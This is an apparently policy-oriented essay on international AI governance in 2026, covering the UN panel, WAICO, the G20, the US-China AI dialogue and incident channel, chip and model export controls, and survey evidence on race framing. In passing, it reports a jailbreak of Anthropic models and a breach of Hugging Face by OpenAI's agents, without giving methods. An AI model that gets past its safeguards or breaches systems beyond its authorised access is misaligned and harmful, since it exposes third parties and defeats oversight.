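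The UN's AI panel can advise governments but can't make them act. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel also has to balance two demands: governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to make credible ones. By December 2026 the panel had produced a preliminary report and a brief. That is a reasonable output for nine months, but it doesn't yet show whether governments will take the panel's advice.

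Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It sits outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

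Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". That aim is very general, and the clearest offer at the launch was Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Many members want this training, so the organisation is more than competition with Washington. But it should not count as progress on frontier safety until it has tested something or agreed on a standard.

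The United States has been moving in the other direction. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 1 September, as G20 ministers and business leaders gathered in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The official also wanted a hands-off approach to regulation, according to *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (The News International, 2026). G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, so as of early December this is still only a request. As host, the United States has some control over the outcome, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had already hollowed out the summit's agenda.

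In the same month as the request, the administration agreed to its incident channel with China. So it objects mainly to institutions that might constrain American companies, and much less to discussing danger with the one country that could match them. That favours the selective hypothesis, because if race language damaged all cooperation equally, the arrangement with the main rival should have been the first to fail.

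### What the other countries can do

In Delhi, the governments of Europe, Canada and India worried instead about depending on American AI. Many of the delegates Perrigo spoke to had this fear after Trump threatened to take Greenland by force and cast doubt on NATO. Some wanted their countries to train their own models or design their own chips. These middle powers could also try to set safety rules together, but Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks they lack leverage, because companies build frontier systems in the United States, "a little bit in China", and almost nowhere else. A treaty among countries with no frontier developers would not cover the main source of danger.

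Leicht's point is strongest for limits on development and weaker for rules about what companies may sell, since American developers want foreign customers and must follow local law to reach them. Vance's complaints about European regulation suggest that it does affect American companies. Under a gentler G7 system, companies report publicly on how they follow a voluntary code of conduct. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the reporting system and was preparing a second version in early 2026.

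A proposal from the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge would allow cooperation without common rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. Turbov expected them to be split along geopolitical lines but found that they had reached similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection and cooperation on security. They differ over methods. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to authorise a system before use, while ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in the local context.

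Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent, and argues that governments should recognise each other's rules when they give equivalent protection, even if the rules differ. This could save a lot of negotiation, but his own example shows how hard it is to judge equivalence. Someone who learns that an AI system rejected their application can challenge the decision. An official's approval of the system before it was used doesn't give them that chance unless somebody tells them about it.

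The idea is more promising for testing. One institute could accept another's finding that a model is too dangerous to release, even if the two used different tests, provided it could see enough of the method to trust the result. This would require the kind of technical exchange that the Seoul ministers planned. Turbov's evidence doesn't show that governments are close to accepting each other's findings, because most of the shared priorities he found concern ordinary uses of AI, such as data protection, and governments can agree on those and still disagree completely about when to stop training a model.

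Turbov also presents the G20 as a forum that has deliberately insulated AI governance from geopolitical tension, with each presidency building on the last. Less than two months after he published this, the American presidency asked members not to build anything new. If the existing G20 principles survive the Miami summit, he can fairly claim that shared priorities last longer than good relations between governments. Otherwise, the convergence he found will look much less durable.

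### The record against the five steps

Governments have made the most progress on exchanging information. They now have a regular international science report, a UN panel and a network of institutes. All three have continued to operate while the United States has talked about winning in AI, although the network's American member now has instructions that partly conflict with this cooperation.

Governments have hardly begun to warn one another of AI incidents multilaterally. The leaders who met in Seoul said they "may" monitor safety incidents together, and the UN panel studied the Hugging Face breach only after it had happened. The only incident channel between governments is bilateral. The Seoul ministers came closest to common testing standards, but the texts of later summits show no follow-up. No summit produced a mutual limit on frontier AI, so there was nothing to verify.

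Race language probably does not fully explain the retreat after Seoul. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, but Macron had already built the summit around investment, and the statement was thin on safety before Washington refused to sign it. French and Indian leaders wanted to present their countries as good places to build AI, which is also a national-interest framing, though not a race against anyone in particular. That aim may have done more to weaken the texts than anything Vance said. The American role is clearer in the later instructions to CAISI and the request to the G20.

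The summits' size also mattered, because thirty governments with advanced AI industries can discuss thresholds for dangerous models more easily than ninety governments of every kind. Many poorer countries worry more about having no useful AI at all than about loss of control. In Delhi Kratsios warned developing countries that they were falling behind, and in Shanghai Xi offered them training. Governments with no frontier developer have little to give up in talks about limits and a lot to gain from cheap access, so they would probably have pushed the summits towards access even if nobody in Washington or Beijing had mentioned a race.

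## Why are the United States and China talking about AI safety at all?

While the AI summits grew larger and vaguer, the United States and China twice started their own talks, first under Biden and then under Trump, who speaks much more openly about winning the AI race. If race language damages cooperation, the second attempt should have gone worse than the first.

### The Biden talks: one meeting and one statement

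Biden and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to a history of the talks from Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan describes the subject as AI risks and global governance, while Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as military uses of AI and calls the meeting "a mismatch". Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

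According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. China saw it largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If this interpretation is right, China had much of what it wanted as soon as the meeting took place, when the United States had barely started on the work of managing risk.

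The Geneva talks produced no substantive agreement. The one concrete result of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a mutual limit, the fourth of the five steps, but a very weak one, because neither government was publicly proposing to hand that decision to a machine and the presidents set up no way to verify compliance. Even this commitment came more than three years after the US National Security Commission on AI called for one of its kind.

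The dialogue did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* mainly blames how the Americans had staffed it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua critic of race framing, finds it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

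This gap began eight months before Biden left office, and he never held a second round. Supporters of the framing hypothesis could still cite the gap as evidence, since most of it fell under Trump. But Trump also escalated a trade war with China in 2025, which would have strained a dialogue on any subject.

### Three summits in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

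American talk of an AI race had not softened by then, but the technology had become more dangerous. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, raised concern in both capitals because it could carry out cyberattacks. The timing suggests that new capabilities did more to restart the talks than any change of tone, although the two presidents were also trying to repair broader relations.

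Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. But by late July the two sides had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send. It now wanted technical rather than political talks, nearly the opposite of its approach to Geneva.

The subject finally came up in New York on 20 September, at a meeting about trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, after several about economics. But Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans came with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that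 count as national security threats.

Xi arrived in Washington that week. On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). China's position was somewhat different. Xi called the same day for AI to stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late the next evening the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Trump evidently does not consider the incident channel a guardrail, or at least not one that could slow American companies down.

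By the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he was willing to use the word "guardrails". He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control the technology. Both remarks are in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). After the summit, Bessent announced a promise to keep humans involved in major military actions, which extends the Lima statement beyond nuclear weapons.

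It is unclear whether officials also held the separate dialogue due in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would take place and who would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department without naming it (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). The dialogue was still pending on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later the presidents discussed AI themselves, and the known results of that month's diplomacy come from their meeting.

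### What the incident channel is, and what it isn't yet

Washington and Beijing published short, nearly identical accounts of the September agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council expected it "in November 2026".

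The two governments also use different terms, with the White House calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and the State Council calling it AI. Trump prefers the newer term, and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry "attaches importance" to the change, but Beijing kept "AI" in its own text.

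For now this probably doesn't matter, because Trump and Bessent use SI as another name for AI. But researchers use "superintelligence" to mean something much more advanced. A future official who read the American text in that sense could argue that an ordinary AI-assisted cyberattack was not an SI incident and that Washington had no duty to report it. Agreeing on one definition would prevent this.

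The governments have not published a definition of an incident either. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what kinds of notification each side would give. Whether Washington should have reported the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, depends on the definition. If the channel is for threats to national security, as the Americans first proposed, Washington could reasonably have kept quiet about a breach involving two companies. If it covers any serious incident involving a country's models, which is closer to how Bessent described it in November, Washington should probably have told Beijing.

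The governments have not publicly explained who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes pointed out. Bessent negotiated the channel, but the US Treasury will not necessarily staff it. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, ABC News reported. If an AI system disrupted a military network, either channel or both might apply, and officials would not want to spend time in a crisis working out which to use.

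Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The comparison is fair, at least in purpose, because a prompt message that an AI system had malfunctioned might prevent retaliation for what looked like a deliberate attack. Xiao and a paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy both raise the danger of such retaliation.

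A message that an AI attack was an accident only helps if the other government believes it. A government that had attacked on purpose would also have a reason to call it an accident, so the receiving government would want evidence, such as records of what the AI system did and who was running it. Those records usually belong to private companies, which have their own reasons to keep them secret, and a government can't warn anyone about an incident that its companies haven't reported to it. A useful channel therefore needs domestic reporting rules and some agreement about sharing technical evidence. Both are harder to arrange than the line of communication the two governments have announced.

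### What Washington wants

Bessent gave the fullest official explanation in New York on 10 November, when he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). In May he had described a narrower aim, keeping powerful models from non-state groups. Both governments have an interest in this because a terrorist group with a capable model could threaten either country, and preventing that doesn't require much trust between them.

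Former officials have offered a more competitive reason. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in July that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going". In Chow's report, Chu calls this "self-preservation" and asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

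This is a good reason to attend the talks, but not to be open in them. A delegation that comes to learn about the other side's weaknesses does best by saying little while the other side speaks freely. Chinese officials can read this reasoning in the South China Morning Post, and they have the same incentive. If both delegations behave this way, the meetings will continue and neither side will learn much about safety.

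Kratsios wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan's report also quotes him rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". His position is consistent with the one the United States took at the Delhi summit. It leaves room for exchanging information, issuing warnings and even making bilateral promises, as long as no international body can enforce them.

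The administration has also reconciled safety talks with the AI race by presenting them as a result of the US being ahead, as Bessent did in his May interview, covered in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). This is direct evidence against Xiao's claim that describing AI as a race makes joint work politically hard to propose, but only for cooperation that doesn't threaten the US lead. A limit on training new models would be much harder to present that way.

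### What Beijing wants

Chinese commentators take the opposite view. Asia Times reported before the September summit that they thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. Each country's public can therefore believe that the other side entered the talks out of weakness, which makes it easier for both governments to keep meeting.

Officially, China wants talks for two reasons. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo said on 28 September that dialogue would help AI develop in a way that benefits people widely, and that it was part of building a stable relationship with the United States based on respect, fairness and equality. The second reason closely matches what Geopolitechs observed about Geneva. In the same remarks, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be at the centre of AI governance. This plainly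 conflicts with Kratsios's position, because Beijing wants bilateral talks alongside global governance and Washington wants them to replace it.

In Shenzhen, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). China may be the more cautious of the two, but Xi's call is weak evidence of that. It doesn't commit China to stop any project, and it appeals to the many governments that would like to see Washington restrained. A proposal to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence of caution.

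Beijing also wanted economic concessions from the same meetings. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side. The same officials were handling trade and AI, so either government could have offered concessions on one in exchange for concessions on the other. The published agreements contain no such exchange. Brookings lists how the AI dialogue relates to American limits on chip sales among the questions the two sides still have to settle.

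One piece of evidence suggests that Beijing does not treat chips as a condition for talking. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip restrictions of 16 November, and Xi said that relations were "generally stable" and improving. He could have responded to the restrictions by cancelling the discussion of AI or refusing to be associated with "minimum guardrails", but he did neither. However, China may have tolerated the restrictions because it wanted the trade truce. In that case, the AI talks continued because they were part of a larger bargain, and they might not outlast it.

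### How much did national interest achieve?

The second attempt at US-China talks on AI achieved more than the first. The Trump administration, which talks constantly about winning, held three summits with Xi in about six months, set up a dialogue and agreed to an incident channel. Its predecessor had managed one meeting and one statement. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AI was far more capable by 2026 and both governments had more to fear from it. But supporters of the framing hypothesis now have to argue that Washington and Beijing would have agreed to even more if Trump and Bessent had spoken differently. That is possible, but nothing in the public record of the negotiations shows it.

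Some observers think the less visible work matters most. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on lower-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The Geneva dialogue lapsed partly because it lacked this institutional support, so permanent staff on both sides would be a real improvement.

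The other reading is that national interest produced cooperation only where the two governments had to give up almost nothing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Nothing the two governments have agreed to since 2023 restricts which models they can train. They have not agreed on common tests, and the mutual limits they have announced cover only military decisions.

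These readings are broadly compatible, and both are close to what the selective hypothesis predicts. The unfinished parts of the channel are a better test of that hypothesis. Defining an incident and naming an office on each side would reveal almost nothing about either country's AI and would help both countries in a crisis. If governments reliably cooperate when doing so is useful and carries little risk, officials should finish this work within months. If the channel still has no definition of an incident and no staff a year from now, the selective hypothesis will have failed on an easy case, and the September announcement will look more like something two presidents wanted for a successful summit.

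## How do export controls and industrial policy affect safety cooperation?

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi discussed "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The rule is one of many export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring chips, software, models or know-how to other countries. Governments that frame AI as a race act on that view largely through such controls, so if the framing harms safety cooperation, the controls should cause some of the harm.

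### How the American chip controls work

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell chips above a certain performance level to China, and its policy was to refuse most applications. The same rules covered machines for making advanced chips, as well as chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which in practice means nearly every advanced chip.

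Companies design chips to stay under export-control thresholds. Nvidia first sold Chinese customers versions of its chips that exchanged data more slowly, and when the US Commerce Department rewrote the threshold in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20 to fit under the new one. The department's main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Chinese customers buy the H200 despite its higher score, as long as the US government got 25% of the revenue.

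In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend its control of chip sales to the rest of the world with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier. The rule also put export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. In May 2025, after protests from companies and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, including controls aimed at Southeast Asia and other hotspots for chip smuggling.

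The rule eventually issued in November 2026 is similar to that option. It closes a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes: a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the department fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights.

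None of this forbids safety research. Few academic safety projects need 760 H200s, so most Chinese research groups can still rent enough computing power abroad for their experiments without exceeding the rental limit. Controls on access to models can harm safety research much more.

### The June order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

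The order seems to have started with a safety problem. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the department divided users by nationality because it was using export law, which is designed to make that distinction.

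The order restricted model testing while it lasted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department's definition of a foreign national includes people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, as well as organisations not incorporated there. That definition would therefore have covered a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute. Independent American researchers also lost access once Anthropic had shut the models down.

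The department may not have had the power to impose these controls. It cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but did not explain how the models served that purpose. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), by Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented". According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that someone who sends a model a question and gets an answer has received an export, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The department could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers, a technique called distillation.

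Whether using a model counts as an export matters a great deal to foreign AI safety institutes. If it does, a British tester might need an American licence to ask a model a single question. If only handing over the weights counts, testers can do much of their work through the ordinary interface and would need permission only for tests that need deeper access. Lifting the order didn't settle which reading is correct.

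The administration's later arrangements raise a similar problem. Under government pressure, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for new frontier models, but officials did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers the framework voluntary in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Companies that aren't sure will probably ask Washington first, and a foreign institute that relies on early access can't plan around rules it hasn't seen.

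The June order offers some support for the hypothesis that national-interest framing undermines cooperation, because it shut out citizens of friendly countries as well as rival ones. But the choice of law explains this exclusion better than talk of an AI race does. The United States had no law designed for dangerous models, so officials used one designed to keep technology from foreigners. A government with a proper testing law could have ordered Anthropic to fix the jailbreak without restricting access by nationality, even if its leaders often talked about winning the race.

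### China's draft list

China's October 2026 proposal is much more careful about research. The commerce and science ministries want to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) invited comments until 15 November and told exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies until the final list takes effect. The proposal would ban exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI.

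According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, the draft also restricts the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. The Biden administration had used the same training threshold in its control on model weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are exempt because their weights are already public, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it does not get this exemption.

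China's draft controls do not cover published papers, and foreigners can still use restricted models through apps and programming interfaces. In answers to reporters, the commerce ministry promised near-automatic licences for open-source releases of AI technology, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. A foreign evaluator would therefore lose little under the draft unless it needed to run a closed model on computers outside China, which counts as an export and would require a licence.

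The draft's main weakness for safety work is in cybersecurity. People who test whether a model can break into computer networks need tools that find vulnerabilities, and perhaps tools that write malicious code. These tools are dual use, meaning they can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The ministry didn't list safety testing among its exemptions, though the exemption for joint research might cover some of it. An explicit exemption for testing would be worthwhile because AI-enabled cyberattacks are probably the danger that the United States and China most clearly share.

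The exemption that protects researchers also covers the open models that are easiest to misuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Under the Chinese draft, a company could publish a model with dangerous abilities under a near-automatic licence, and the model would then be in the public domain and outside the controls.

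Beijing could still become stricter. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Such limits would hinder foreign testers far more than the October draft would.

### Mixed motives

Both governments restrict exports partly for reasons other than safety, and each can see the other's reasons. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and keep dangerous tools from non-state groups. Rong connects the new list to a business deal. Manus, a company that had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities investigated within two weeks and prohibited the purchase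 in April 2026. They worried about losing a valuable company and its technology, and the new list would help officials stop similar deals earlier.

The American case for chip controls rests on national security, but the decision to allow H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the price weakened it, because the payment does not make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the controls are meant to raise money or to keep China behind, and suspect American safety proposals of having the same motives.

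Some Chinese commentators already talk this way. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, complained in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that "certain countries" restrict China's ability to do research while forcing it to transfer technology. Global Times is state-run, so his complaint is better evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear than of what officials privately believe. Beijing also objects to American restrictions while adding its own. Five days after the draft appeared, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry objected to American measures.

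This distrust didn't keep Trump and Xi from discussing AI in Shenzhen. An incident channel needs little trust in the other side's motives, because a government can use a warning even if it dislikes the sender. Common testing standards need much more trust, because if an American institute found a Chinese model unsafe, Beijing would have to decide whether the institute had found a real fault or was helping American companies sell their own models.

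### Industrial policy and the interest in lighter rules

That suspicion would have some basis. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also recommended that the United States build up its own open models. The security worry may be sound, but a government that followed both recommendations would be judging the safety of products it was trying to replace.

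The American plan to export the whole technology stack has a similar problem, because the November rule favours American companies in the five newly controlled countries. In those countries, data centre operators headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption from the new licence requirement, though their suppliers must report the shipments. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia generally needs the licence. This difference in treatment makes sense if American operators are easier to supervise, but it fits badly with Kratsios's advice in Delhi that countries should build sovereign AI.

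At least two of the five countries, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation that China proposed. China's commerce ministry has promised WAICO members easier technology exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. A government that finds American chips hard to get may therefore turn to China for its technology and its safety rules. If enough governments did this, countries would find it harder to agree on common testing standards, because each group of countries would have standards suited to its supplier.

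As part of Europe's sovereign AI programme, the EU plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres costing about €30 billion in total, Xinhua reported in November 2026. These could help safety cooperation, because European governments could use some of the capacity to test open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without asking Washington or Beijing for access. But governments will also want companies to use the centres, and strict rules on training could leave the centres with few customers.

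The US government acquired a financial interest of this kind when it took a share of H200 sales. If Chinese companies bought $10 billion worth, it would collect $2.5 billion, and it would lose that income under any agreement that limited the chips. Private companies have more at stake. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The affected firms have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments to the Commerce Department.

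A company worried about Chinese competition has some commercial reason to prefer limits that bind both the United States and China to limits that bind only the United States. Stratfor argues that American limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese companies win foreign customers. Companies will use this argument against any safety rule that binds only one country, and it is often a fair one, but it is much weaker against a rule that binds both.

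### Do controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of chip controls make a serious case that the controls could help both safety and cooperation. If the controls keep China behind, American developers can slow down to make their models safe without losing the lead. Controls might also reduce the number of companies able to build frontier models, which would make any later agreement on limits easier to negotiate and check.

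AsiaOne reported that export controls had so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Chinese companies, though the Chinese companies were narrowing the gap with workarounds. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. It isn't clear how much of that gap the controls caused, since American developers also had far more money to spend.

Smuggling and other workarounds have reduced the delay that the controls were supposed to cause. SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips. House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation, which officials may have mishandled, into diversion through Singapore, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*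 (EconoTimes, 2026). The smuggling makes a long U.S. lead less likely, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more chips without them.

China is also developing substitutes. Global Times reported that China's draft list would restrict exports of designs for AI chips built in stacked layers. This suggests that Beijing thinks it has chip technology worth protecting, but it is weak evidence of whether Chinese chips can match Nvidia's.

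A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety. Conner reports that the American framework gives the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. A lead of several months is therefore longer than the official testing period. Neither the government nor the companies have to spend the remaining time on safety, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes it less likely that they will. The export controls may well have gained some time, but without a commitment to slow down, developers can use it to get further ahead.

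Controls could also give Washington something to trade. Bessent believes that China wants to talk because of the American lead, and he may be right. But when the United States gave up one of its most valuable restrictions in December 2025, it asked for money and announced no Chinese safety commitment in return. The decision showed that chip controls are negotiable. Next time, Washington could ask China to let foreign testers access its closed models, for example, which Beijing could do without revealing how the models were made.

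The last argument for controls is that they make computing power easier to monitor, which could later help with verification. The November rule helps somewhat, because it requires data centre operators to find out which customers have Chinese parent companies and how much computing power those customers use. But it may also make monitoring harder. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run them. When a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips, the operator is accountable to American regulators. If the company moves the training to China, the US government can no longer observe the stage at which a developer creates a dangerous model.

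## Does the race framing change decisions, or only describe a rivalry?

American officials talked about winning the AI race both when they tightened chip controls and when they agreed to an incident channel with China. The diplomatic record can't show what they would have done if they had spoken differently. Experiments can test the effect of framing more directly, because researchers randomly assign people to read different messages about the same rivalry and then compare their answers. A few such experiments are relevant to AI and China, but they tested members of the public, not officials.

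### The 2018 survey experiment

The most direct test is old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov ran in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Every respondent read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter of them, the control group, read nothing more. The others also read one of three short news articles:

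- The nationalist article argued that Washington should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo in which a security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The article on arms-race risks warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control. It quoted Elon Musk on competition between nations as the likeliest cause of a third world war.
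- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought that AI could be a disaster for civilisation or, if people managed it properly, could serve the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The average scores below are calculated from the published responses, following Zhang and Dafoe in counting "don't know" as the overall average.

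| Group | Agree: invest more | Average score | Agree: cooperate | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Arms-race risks | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

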